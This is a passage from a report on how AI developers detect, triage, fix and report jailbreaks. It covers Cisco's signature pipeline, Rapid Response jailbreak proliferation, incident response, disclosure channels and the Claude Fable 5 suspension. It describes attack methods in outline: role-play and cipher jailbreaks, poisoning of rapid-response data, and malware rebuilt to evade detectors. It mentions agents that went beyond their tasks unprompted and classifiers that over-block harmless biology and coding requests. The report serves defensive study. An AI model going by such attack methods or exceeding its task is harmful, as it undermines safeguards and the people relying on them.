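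Bounties can uncover an attack before criminals use it, but both programmes concentrate on biology and pay mainly for universal jailbreaks. They reveal little about narrow jailbreaks or what ordinary users send. Anthropic also forbids participants to publish their jailbreaks without permission, even after it has fixed them. This makes the jailbreaks less likely to be copied, but other developers may not learn that their models have the same weakness.

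Researchers outside these programmes also report jailbreaks directly, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, or publish them. Sangfor's analysts collect techniques from new research papers, security forums, customers' reports and the company's own red-teaming. They gather at least 30 examples of each technique, which a system can then use to generate training data. Publication also helps attackers. Creo and colleagues warn that if researchers publish jailbreaks more sophisticated than those in circulation, people could do widespread harm with them before defences catch up.

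Forums show which jailbreaks people are sharing, and often how popular each one is. On a site like JailbreakChat, an analyst could start with the templates gaining votes fastest. But forum posts need checking, as the labelling errors in JailbreakHub show, and paid templates may never appear on a public forum. Votes also don't show whether a jailbreak works on a particular model, so operators have to test it on their own models.

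## How a new attack becomes a released fix

An operator that learns of a new jailbreak has to decide how urgent it is, build a detector and release that detector without disrupting harmless use. Swanda and colleagues describe in detail how Cisco does this for the guardrails it supplies to other companies, but they don't report detection rates or how long a new signature usually takes to reach customers.

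### Deciding what to work on first

Every night, Cisco's system collects the past day's research papers, security blog posts and vulnerability reports. Analysts can add reports by hand, and the company's own researchers contribute attacks they have found. The system removes duplicates and gives each report a priority score:

$$P = \frac{T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E}{3}$$

- $T$ is the average priority of the attack techniques in the report. Cisco keeps a ranked list of techniques, based on how likely and how damaging each one is.
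- $M$ is the average priority of the models or applications that the attack affects. Leading models rank high because attackers gain more by breaking them.
- $S$ is the credibility of the source.
- $E$ is ease of implementation. It combines how easily attackers could use the method, whether a signature could detect it, and whether data or code for producing examples already exists.

The weights add up to 3, so $P$ is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 5. If $T = 5$, $M = 4$, $S = 3$ and $E = 4$, then $P$ is (5 + 2 + 3 + 2)/3 = 4.0. Reports with $P$ above a threshold go to an analyst, and the system archives the rest.

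The formula can underrate new techniques. A technique that isn't on Cisco's list gets the lowest priority by default, and research papers that haven't been peer reviewed get a low credibility score. If both $T$ and $S$ in the example were 1, the score would fall to 2.0, even though the attack would be just as easy to use. Analysts can correct the system's labels, and can raise the priority of a particular threat for 30, 60 or 90 days. Because $E$ rises when an attack is easy to write a signature for, the score isn't purely a measure of danger. That is reasonable for a work queue, since it favours attacks that analysts can deal with quickly.

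### From a draft rule to customers

When an analyst picks up a report, a language model drafts a summary of how the attack works, which models it affects, how often it succeeds and whether a signature would suit it. The analyst checks the draft against the original source and looks for existing detectors that already cover the attack. If none does, a program picks out distinctive patterns and the analyst writes a YARA rule. The rule then passes through three stages:

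1. Cisco runs the updated rule set on every prompt in its database and compares the matches with those of the previous set. The database holds public datasets, generated attacks, translations and, where customers allow it, their own prompts.
2. In a staging environment, Cisco runs the whole guardrail on a large set of stored prompts. The classifiers haven't changed, so the system reuses their saved scores, which makes this test quick and cheap.
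3. Cisco releases the rule to customers gradually. It can add a shadow deployment first, in which the rule runs on live traffic but can't block anything.

A gradual release limits the damage from mistakes that didn't show up in tests on the stored prompts. Suppose a rule blocks one harmless message in 10,000, and customers send 10 million messages a day. If the rule first goes to customers who send 1% of those messages, it blocks about 10 harmless messages on the first day instead of 1,000.

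Cisco never edits a guardrail version after releasing it. It runs each new version alongside the old one and moves customers to it, so it can undo a bad release by sending their requests back to the old version.

These tests also depend on accurate labels. Suppose an operator wants a false positive rate of 0.1%, but 0.3% of the stored prompts labelled harmless are really attacks. A perfect detector would flag those attacks and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.3%. Swanda and colleagues therefore consider a labelling error rate unworkable if it exceeds the intended false positive rate.

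### Why a classifier takes longer to release

| | New signature | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write a rule | Generate and label examples, then retrain |
| Decisions that can change | Only those on messages that match the rule | Those on any message |
| Shadow deployment | Optional | Standard |
| Release time | Meant to be short, but Cisco gives no figure | Several days to weeks |

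A rule's effect is easier to predict than a retrained classifier's because a rule that raises its own alerts can only add flags. If running a new rule on 10 million stored prompts flags 40 that the old guardrail passed, an analyst can read all 40. A retrained classifier might flag 10,000 of the same 10 million prompts, as many as its predecessor, but add 3,000 new flags and drop 3,000 old ones. The overall flag rate would stay the same despite 6,000 changed decisions.

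Cisco's analysts and the classifier's developers examine the prompts on which the old and new versions disagree. Before releasing the new version, they also compare the two versions' recall, false positive rates and flag rates. They correct any repeated mistakes with signatures. Cisco can't always read customers' prompts during a shadow deployment, so it sometimes has to compare flag rates on synthetic or previously stored prompts, which may miss problems specific to one customer.

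Signatures can block copies of a new attack while a slower fix is being prepared. Suppose users send a new template 200 times a day and a retrained classifier takes 14 days to arrive. Without a signature, 2,800 copies reach the model in that time. A signature that goes live after one day and blocks 80% of the copies from then on reduces this to 720. The benefit would be smaller if attackers noticed the signature and reworded the template.

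### Rapid Response

The classifier also needs many examples of an attack that analysts may have seen only once. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to generate more examples, called jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads one observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes new jailbreaks that use the same strategy for other harmful requests. The operator then uses the enlarged collection to adapt its guard, the model that screens prompts.

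The researchers' benchmark used six attack methods, including Crescendo and requests written in cipher. They protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models with Llama Guard 2, a classifier applied to the prompt. For each attack method, they used Llama 3.1 70B to generate 1,000 attempted variants. They then tested five defences on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions, such as requests in a different cipher.

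| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained guard | Trains Llama Guard 2 on the attacks, their variants and harmless prompts | Best on both same-kind and altered attacks |
| Regular expressions | A language model writes a pattern for each attack and variant, and a program rejects patterns that match known harmless prompts | Strong on same-kind attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
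| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on the prompts' embeddings | Much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples in the guard's instructions | Shows the guard the five stored attacks most similar to each new prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than the regular expressions did |
| Defensive suffix | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks |

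After retraining on one example of each attack method, the guard cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered ones. If 500 of 1,000 attacks had succeeded before retraining, about 2 would still succeed if they were of the same kind, or 32 if they were altered. The regular expressions, also based on one example, cut the success rate more than 15-fold for attacks of the same kind. They were weak against altered attacks, as signatures usually are.

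Much of the retrained guard's improvement came from the generated variants. Without them, about 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used all 1,000 attempts per method. For the regular expressions, the variants reduced the attack success rate by only about half.

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat. Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable. It was small for the retrained guard, whose threshold they had reset to keep refusals constant on the training data. The increase could be larger in production. The harmless training prompts came from WildChat too, which may have helped the guard on this test. WildChat had also been filtered for inappropriate content, which probably removed many of the borderline requests that a guard is most likely to misjudge.

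Some generated variants were also faulty. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but was instead a question about how to build a device from household items to warn a community in an emergency. If enough such prompts are labeled as attacks in the training data, the guard may learn to flag harmless safety questions.

Peng and colleagues also assumed that the operator could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and the attackers in their experiment did not adapt to the new guard. They warn that attackers who know about the method might exploit it, as Huang and colleagues later did in *Rapid Poison* by corrupting the examples. Rapid response also helps little if a single harmful reply can cause serious damage.

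### Later tests of the same idea

Anthropic tested jailbreak proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. Retraining the classifier on variants of the first half reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%, according to Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report. This is stronger evidence than the altered attacks in *Rapid Response*, because people wrote the later prompts while trying to break a real defence. However, those people were attacking the older classifiers and could not adapt to the retrained one.

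The new classifier also blocked more harmless science questions. On the biology questions in GPQA, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believed that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data could lower the rate.

Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore sets a target of days to weeks, depending on how serious the jailbreak is. The safeguards report gives 1 to 10 days for many classifier adjustments and weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence.

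Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available for no more than one day in every five to ten. Whether this holds depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how fast Anthropic fixes them. If each one stays usable for five days and a new one appears every 50 days, one is available 10% of the time. If a new one appears every 10 days, the figure is 50%.

Sangfor's automated system also generates variants, and Ming and colleagues report how long each step takes. A person spends about two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples. The system then takes five hours to generate about 4,000 training examples, three to check and select them, and six to retrain the guardrail, for a total of 16 hours. Ming and colleagues describe six rounds in detail, two of which needed about eight more hours of training. Sangfor's staff had previously taken 40 to 90 hours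 per threat. None of these figures includes the review before release.

The system decides what to do next from the new guardrail's $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The guardrail must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates fresh data. If it scores between 90 and 95, it gets extra training. After two failures, a person takes over. Between April and June 2026, a person had to take over for only one of 15 threats, an attack in a language that the models writing the examples handled poorly.

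A score of 95 is a weak guarantee against false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a guardrail that catches 97% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 7% of the harmless ones still scores 95.1. Sangfor's published results are better than this minimum. For requests about gambling, recall rose from 42.6% to 98.9% and the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

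In each round, Sangfor retrains the original base model on all the examples kept so far, so it can discard a bad version without carrying that version's errors into the next one. This also seems to preserve the guardrail's existing abilities. Over the six rounds, its scores improved on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by only 0.2 points on the other.

Other systems update their guards differently. *AdaptiveGuard* makes a smaller adjustment to the existing model, which was sometimes faster in Ming and colleagues' tests but gave a lower final score on all six threats. *DARWIN* (2026) trains its guard against a program that keeps developing new attacks, so it doesn't have to wait for users to send them. The guard averaged 95.0% recall on nine benchmarks, but recall doesn't measure how many harmless prompts it would block.

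### Fixing false alarms

To correct a classifier's false positives, developers usually need harmless examples that closely resemble the attacks. Sangfor's generator, for instance, rewrites harmless requests in the style of a new jailbreak, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to treat the style itself as harmful. After the update for role-play jailbreaks, the false positive rate on that style fell from 66.9% to 1.7%, while recall stayed at about 97%.

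Anthropic made a much broader fix in August 2026, when it revised Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. The company had accepted a very wide safety margin at launch because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. The rewrite cut the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5, a less capable model, by about 85%. Anthropic expected this to help most with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

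The 85% figure shows that the classifier became much less restrictive, but not that it became more accurate, because raising the threshold alone would also have reduced the number of blocked requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research requests, but it published no recall figures for either version. The classifier that Anthropic retrained during the June 2026 suspension had instead blocked more harmless requests.

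An operator that loosens a classifier needs to test it on old jailbreaks as well as on the harmless prompts it had wrongly blocked. Otherwise, the fix could let through an attack that an earlier update had stopped.

### Retiring old rules

Rules also accumulate, and even very precise ones can together cause many false alarms. In *Rapid Response*, the language model tried to write a regular expression for each of roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and variants, and a match with any expression blocked the prompt. If 2,000 rules each match a different harmless prompt in every million, they produce 2,000 false alarms per million prompts, twice as many as a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

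Cisco's security research group, Talos, has retired old malware signatures, though Swanda and colleagues don't describe how Cisco retires jailbreak rules. Talos maintains ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner whose signature collection had grown since 2002. In November 2025, Talos announced that it would retire signatures that had not matched any files in its own or its partners' data for a long time (ClamAV, 2025). The two main signature files totalled 225 MB in September and about 107 MB after the retirement in December (ClamAV, 2025). Talos still checks whether the retired signatures would match current threats, and it promises to restore any that become useful again.

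The main reason to retire a jailbreak rule is to prevent false alarms. Saving memory or computing time matters less, because prompts are short and text matching is fast. Keeping a rule that matches nothing does little harm. The best candidates for retirement are rules that still match harmless prompts but no longer catch attacks, or that only catch attacks the classifier also recognises.

Even then, an operator can stop using a rule to block requests and still run it on stored traffic, so that analysts notice if the template returns. The operator should also keep the original attack and some variants as test cases, because a later retraining could make the classifier miss the attack again. The old rule would then need to be put back.

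## From an alert to incident response

An updated detector stops later copies of an attack, but the operator still has to find out who has already used it, what they obtained and who needs to know. Only a small share of alerts call for all this work, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of event:

- **Alert:** a detector has flagged a prompt, a reply or an account.
- **Confirmed attempt:** a reviewer has found that the user really did try to get past the safeguards.
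- **Confirmed success:** the model's reply contains what the safeguards should have prevented.
- **Incident:** something has happened that needs an organised response. Laws use narrower definitions, usually based on harm.

A confirmed jailbreak isn't always an incident. If it only makes the model swear, the fix can wait for the next routine update. But even a blocked attempt can become an incident if it leads investigators to a larger operation.

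### The stages of a response

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the company's investigations of misuse into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. For a jailbreak, the operator also needs to test whether the attack still works. A full response might look like this:

| Stage | What the operator does | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decides whether the alert is real and how urgent it is | The whole conversation, the detector's version and score, the reviewer's verdict and reasons |
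| Reproduction | Tries the attack on a test copy of the model | Model version, system prompt, settings and the result of every try |
| Scoping | Looks for other uses of the attack | The search rule, the dates it covered, all matches and the verdict on each |
| Containment | Blocks the attack and restricts accounts or features | The time of each measure, the reason for it and who approved it |
| Repair | Updates the detectors or the model | Old and new versions, with their test results |
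| Notification | Tells customers, other developers or authorities | Who learned what and when, and when the operator first knew |
| Review | Works out why the safeguards failed | Causes, missed warnings and agreed changes |

The order is flexible. If a model is giving out dangerous instructions, the operator should block the template before looking for other users. It should also copy the relevant conversations immediately, because routine deletion may remove them during the investigation.

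Attempts to reproduce a jailbreak can fail even when the original attack succeeded, because a model's replies vary between attempts. A jailbreak that works 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). The stored reply is therefore better evidence of the original success than a later test. Reproducing the attack is more useful for finding out whether it still works and whether it works with other payloads.

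A signature is often enough to contain a jailbreak, but some developers can also withdraw a whole model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said it could return to an earlier model version worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use. It had rolled back GPT-4o in this way after an update made the model too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could return to an earlier version within 12 hours and had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year. Returning to an earlier version only helps against a jailbreak if that version resists it.

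### How much work triage takes

The software company Snowflake published detailed figures on triage in October 2026. Its reviewers examined 610 sessions in which a detector had flagged something the company's own AI agents did.

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
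| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |

The detector looked for many kinds of dangerous activity, not only jailbreaks, and mainly for people using agents for cyber misuse. In some of the 21 confirmed cases, the agent had gone beyond its task without anyone telling it to. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much work triage takes than of how precise a jailbreak detector would be.

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections, precision would be only 8%. At 20 minutes per session, reviewing all 610 would take about 203 hours, or nearly ten hours for each confirmed case. Snowflake cautions that these results don't measure accuracy in production. The results also don't measure recall, because reviewers only saw sessions that the detector had flagged.

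Most false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. To tell the two apart, reviewers needed to see the original request, evidence of authorisation and the effects of the agent's actions. Snowflake could check what its own staff had permission to do. A model developer usually can't do this for a customer's employees, so it would probably have to leave more cases unresolved.

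Snowflake also keeps records that let someone check the reviewers' work later. It saves the exact data, instructions and settings for each run of the detector. Reviewers must give a reason for every verdict, and they can add to the record but not overwrite it. If the detector crashes or returns an empty answer, the system records a failure instead of a harmless session, so that a gap in monitoring isn't mistaken for a period without attacks.

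### Retrospective search

Once reviewers have confirmed one use of a template, the operator can run a signature for it over stored traffic to find out who else used it and when it first appeared. This is one of the best uses of signatures. Signatures can't recognise new attacks, but that doesn't matter here because the analyst already has the text. False matches also do less harm than in an inline check because they don't block anyone. A general jailbreak classifier is less suitable because it would return suspicious conversations of every kind.

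In a hypothetical case, a chatbot operator keeps traffic for 30 days. On 14 September, a classifier flags a reply that contains malware.

1. A reviewer reads the conversation and finds a long role-play template followed by a request for the malware. The model complied, so this is a confirmed success.
2. On a test copy of the model, the template works with eight of ten other harmful requests. The jailbreak is probably universal, and the operator treats it as an incident.
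3. An analyst picks three odd phrases from the template and writes a rule that requires any two of them. In the stored traffic, the rule matches 212 prompts from 64 accounts, the earliest from 24 August.
4. Reviewers find that 38 of these prompts, from nine accounts, only quote the template, for example to ask how it works. The other 174 prompts, from 55 accounts, are attempts.
5. The reviewers read the replies to those attempts. Seventeen of the 55 accounts received at least one harmful reply.
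6. The analyst runs a looser search for near-duplicates and finds six attempts from one more account, using an earlier wording. They began on 17 August, and one succeeded.

| What the account did | Accounts | Earliest use | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only quoted the template | 9 | – | None |
| Tried it without success | 38 | 25 August | Warn, or watch for further attempts |
| Received a harmful reply | 18 | 17 August | Suspend or restrict during the investigation |

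The account that used the earlier wording may belong to the template's author. But the stored text only goes back to 15 August, so someone could have used the template before then. The search also doesn't cover customers with zero retention. One of the 18 accounts is an API key that thousands of a company's customers share, so before suspending the key, the operator asks the company to identify the user.

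An investigation can also start with a group of accounts instead of a piece of text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search of 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with notable dual-use potential. This kind of search doesn't depend on known wording, but it leads investigators to review the activity of many harmless researchers.

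### Warnings, checks, suspensions and appeals

An operator should base its response on the strength of the evidence and the harm a mistake would cause. A warning may be enough for someone who tried a popular jailbreak once out of curiosity, though it also tells a serious attacker that the operator noticed. Extra checks, such as a lower blocking threshold or proof of identity, let a person keep working while the operator learns more. A temporary suspension makes sense if waiting could be dangerous, but a permanent ban should require confirmed misuse.

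A wrongly suspended user needs a way to appeal, preferably to someone other than the original reviewer. The operator can add successful appeals to its harmless training examples. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes. These numbers don't measure how often bans are mistaken, because some wrongly banned people never appeal. In a separate study of cyber operations, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

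A flagged account may belong to a victim. Anthropic describes attackers who used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another attacker rotated through stolen keys so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' traffic. The operator has to cancel a stolen key to stop the attack, but should contact its owner and issue a new key instead of treating the owner as the culprit.

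### Documented cases

Threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI describe what happened after the companies detected misuse. Many of these cases involved no known jailbreak template, but they show how incident response works in practice.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Claude isn't available. The platform's developers later changed it to route biology prompts to more permissive models.

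Anthropic banned the associated accounts, helped take down the networks that hid the users' locations, and informed affected AI companies and governments. The classifier had worked, but the operator regained access within days despite the blocks and bans. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through new consumer accounts under new identities.

Some responses also produced new detectors:

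- After discovering a cybercrime operation, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts, developed a classifier for that kind of activity and introduced a new detection method. It also shared technical details with authorities.
- In a case from the September 2026 report, a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detections from the operation's "behavioral signatures", which describe how an actor works instead of the text of one prompt.

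OpenAI's reports describe similar action against accounts. Between February 2024 and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). *Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) covers accounts that tried to develop malware. OpenAI linked these accounts to criminal groups through posts on Telegram. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company banned accounts behind a fake dating agency. The investigation in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later shared further signals with other companies and authorities.

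These reports can't show how much misuse the companies catch, because each company selects its own cases. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Two of the investigations above began with outside tips, so monitoring alone might have missed the operations or found them later.

New detectors can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Attackers could rewrite jailbreak templates in the same way. An AI company that wanted to extract Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Searching past requests for those techniques could lead investigators back to the test run.

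### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority of a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing and repairing the damage. Sending another developer a signature for a new jailbreak is information sharing, while blocking the jailbreak template and suspending accounts is incident response.

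In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first phase. The agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or monitoring. The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements but doesn't say how many jailbreaks its members shared.

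Signatures suit this kind of exchange because a company can share a rule without sharing any user's conversation. The recipient should still test the rule on its own traffic.

The Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and other minor events, and warns that broad reporting duties could bury serious cases under trivial ones. It is also concerned that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its members would have to meet any such duties, so they have an interest in narrow definitions of what must be reported. But Snowflake's figures support the concern about trivial reports, since a rule that made every flag reportable would have produced 610 reports for 21 confirmed cases.

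Large-scale reporting is easier when the material is well defined. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Of these, 84% came from comparing files with hashes of known child sexual abuse material, and another 13% came from a classifier for new material. Hashes work well here because these files circulate as exact copies, unlike most jailbreak prompts.

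### Whether a jailbreak is legally reportable

A jailbreak alone is not reportable under either California's SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It can become part of a reportable event if it contributes to serious harm.

State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
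- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A user's jailbreak would most likely fall under the second category, which requires the model to materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

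California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Read literally, the law applies the shorter deadline only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. A developer that discovers a jailbreak before anyone is harmed may therefore not have to report it under this law, although it can still warn the police.

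The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, to report serious incidents. According to Recital 115, this duty arises when a model's development or use causes such an incident. The recital mentions circumvention of safety measures separately, as something providers should consider when protecting their models.

The details for companies that sign up to it are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The deadline depends on the harm to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly:

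| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even a reasonable suspicion of involvement. Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to write malware, breaks into a hospital's network and causes $20 million in damage. Under the Code, this would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company must report within five days. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the damage is far below its threshold and a human directed the attack.

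The first report to the EU doesn't have to explain the root cause, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern that short deadlines produce unreliable analysis. The final report, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident, must cover the inputs involved and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. It must also include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, so a jailbreak that did no harm could appear in the report on a later incident.

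Companies must keep this documentation for at least five years, whereas they usually store conversations for 30 days. On 4 November 2025, the European Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Separate draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) covers only high-risk AI systems.

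China's rules are broader in one respect. According to the Future of Life Institute, providers of generative AI must report unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities, even when no deaths or large losses have resulted.

### Channels for people outside the company

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that an outside researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. Gleave heads FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research non-profit. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either had no programme for reporting security flaws or excluded jailbreaks from it.

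Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply. The article suggests that companies may ignore such reports because a written record could help someone sue them later, but a shortage of staff could also explain one unanswered email.

Their second complaint concerns the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties. It is unclear whether researchers who sign them may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy makes sense until a company has fixed a jailbreak, but is harder to justify afterwards. The companies also do the grading themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see, and have an incentive to rate submissions as minor.

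Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and the *Rapid Response* experiments support this. They also tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method or track a report.

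Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 addresses several of the objections. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports year-round and publish the criteria it uses to grade them. They also propose an independent organisation that would receive and grade reports, alert all affected developers at once, and allow publication after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work in conventional computer security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the centre, though developers can still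 choose whether to act on them.

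## Rating the severity of a jailbreak, and the Fable 5 suspension

Who grades a jailbreak, and by what criteria, matters most when a developer and a government disagree about how dangerous it is. Such a disagreement led to Claude Fable 5 being taken offline in June 2026, three days after its release. Two proposals for a common rating scale followed, in July and November.

### From release to suspension and back

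Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The public got Fable 5, with its two-stage safeguard and unusually wide safety margin.

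Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. US officials learned of this within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. By its account, the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

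On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. This included Anthropic staff who were not US citizens, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS notes that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

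Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

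The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different one.

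### The dispute over how serious it was

During the suspension, Anthropic called the bypass "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report, it tried the same tasks on other models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work that Fable 5 would otherwise have blocked as a precaution.

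The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* summarises the government's concern that if someone can jailbreak a leading model into helping with cyberattacks, people who threaten national security could gain that ability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that a limited jailbreak can be dangerous if it works in a high-risk field such as hacking.

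Officials also had some reason to fear that a small bypass would grow. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours. CNAS attributes the increase in speed to an automated method the institute developed in February, which uses only the system's responses to improve an attack.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have unlocked more if someone had tried it on harder targets. Anthropic also stood to gain most from a low estimate of severity. CAISI tested the strength of the safeguards, not the severity of a single bypass.

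The end of the controls didn't settle how serious the reported bypass was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but that statement doesn't assess the original report. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier did little for security, because it blocked work that weaker models would still do. Its main benefit would then have been to help end the suspension, while it mistakenly blocked more of programmers' requests.

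### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

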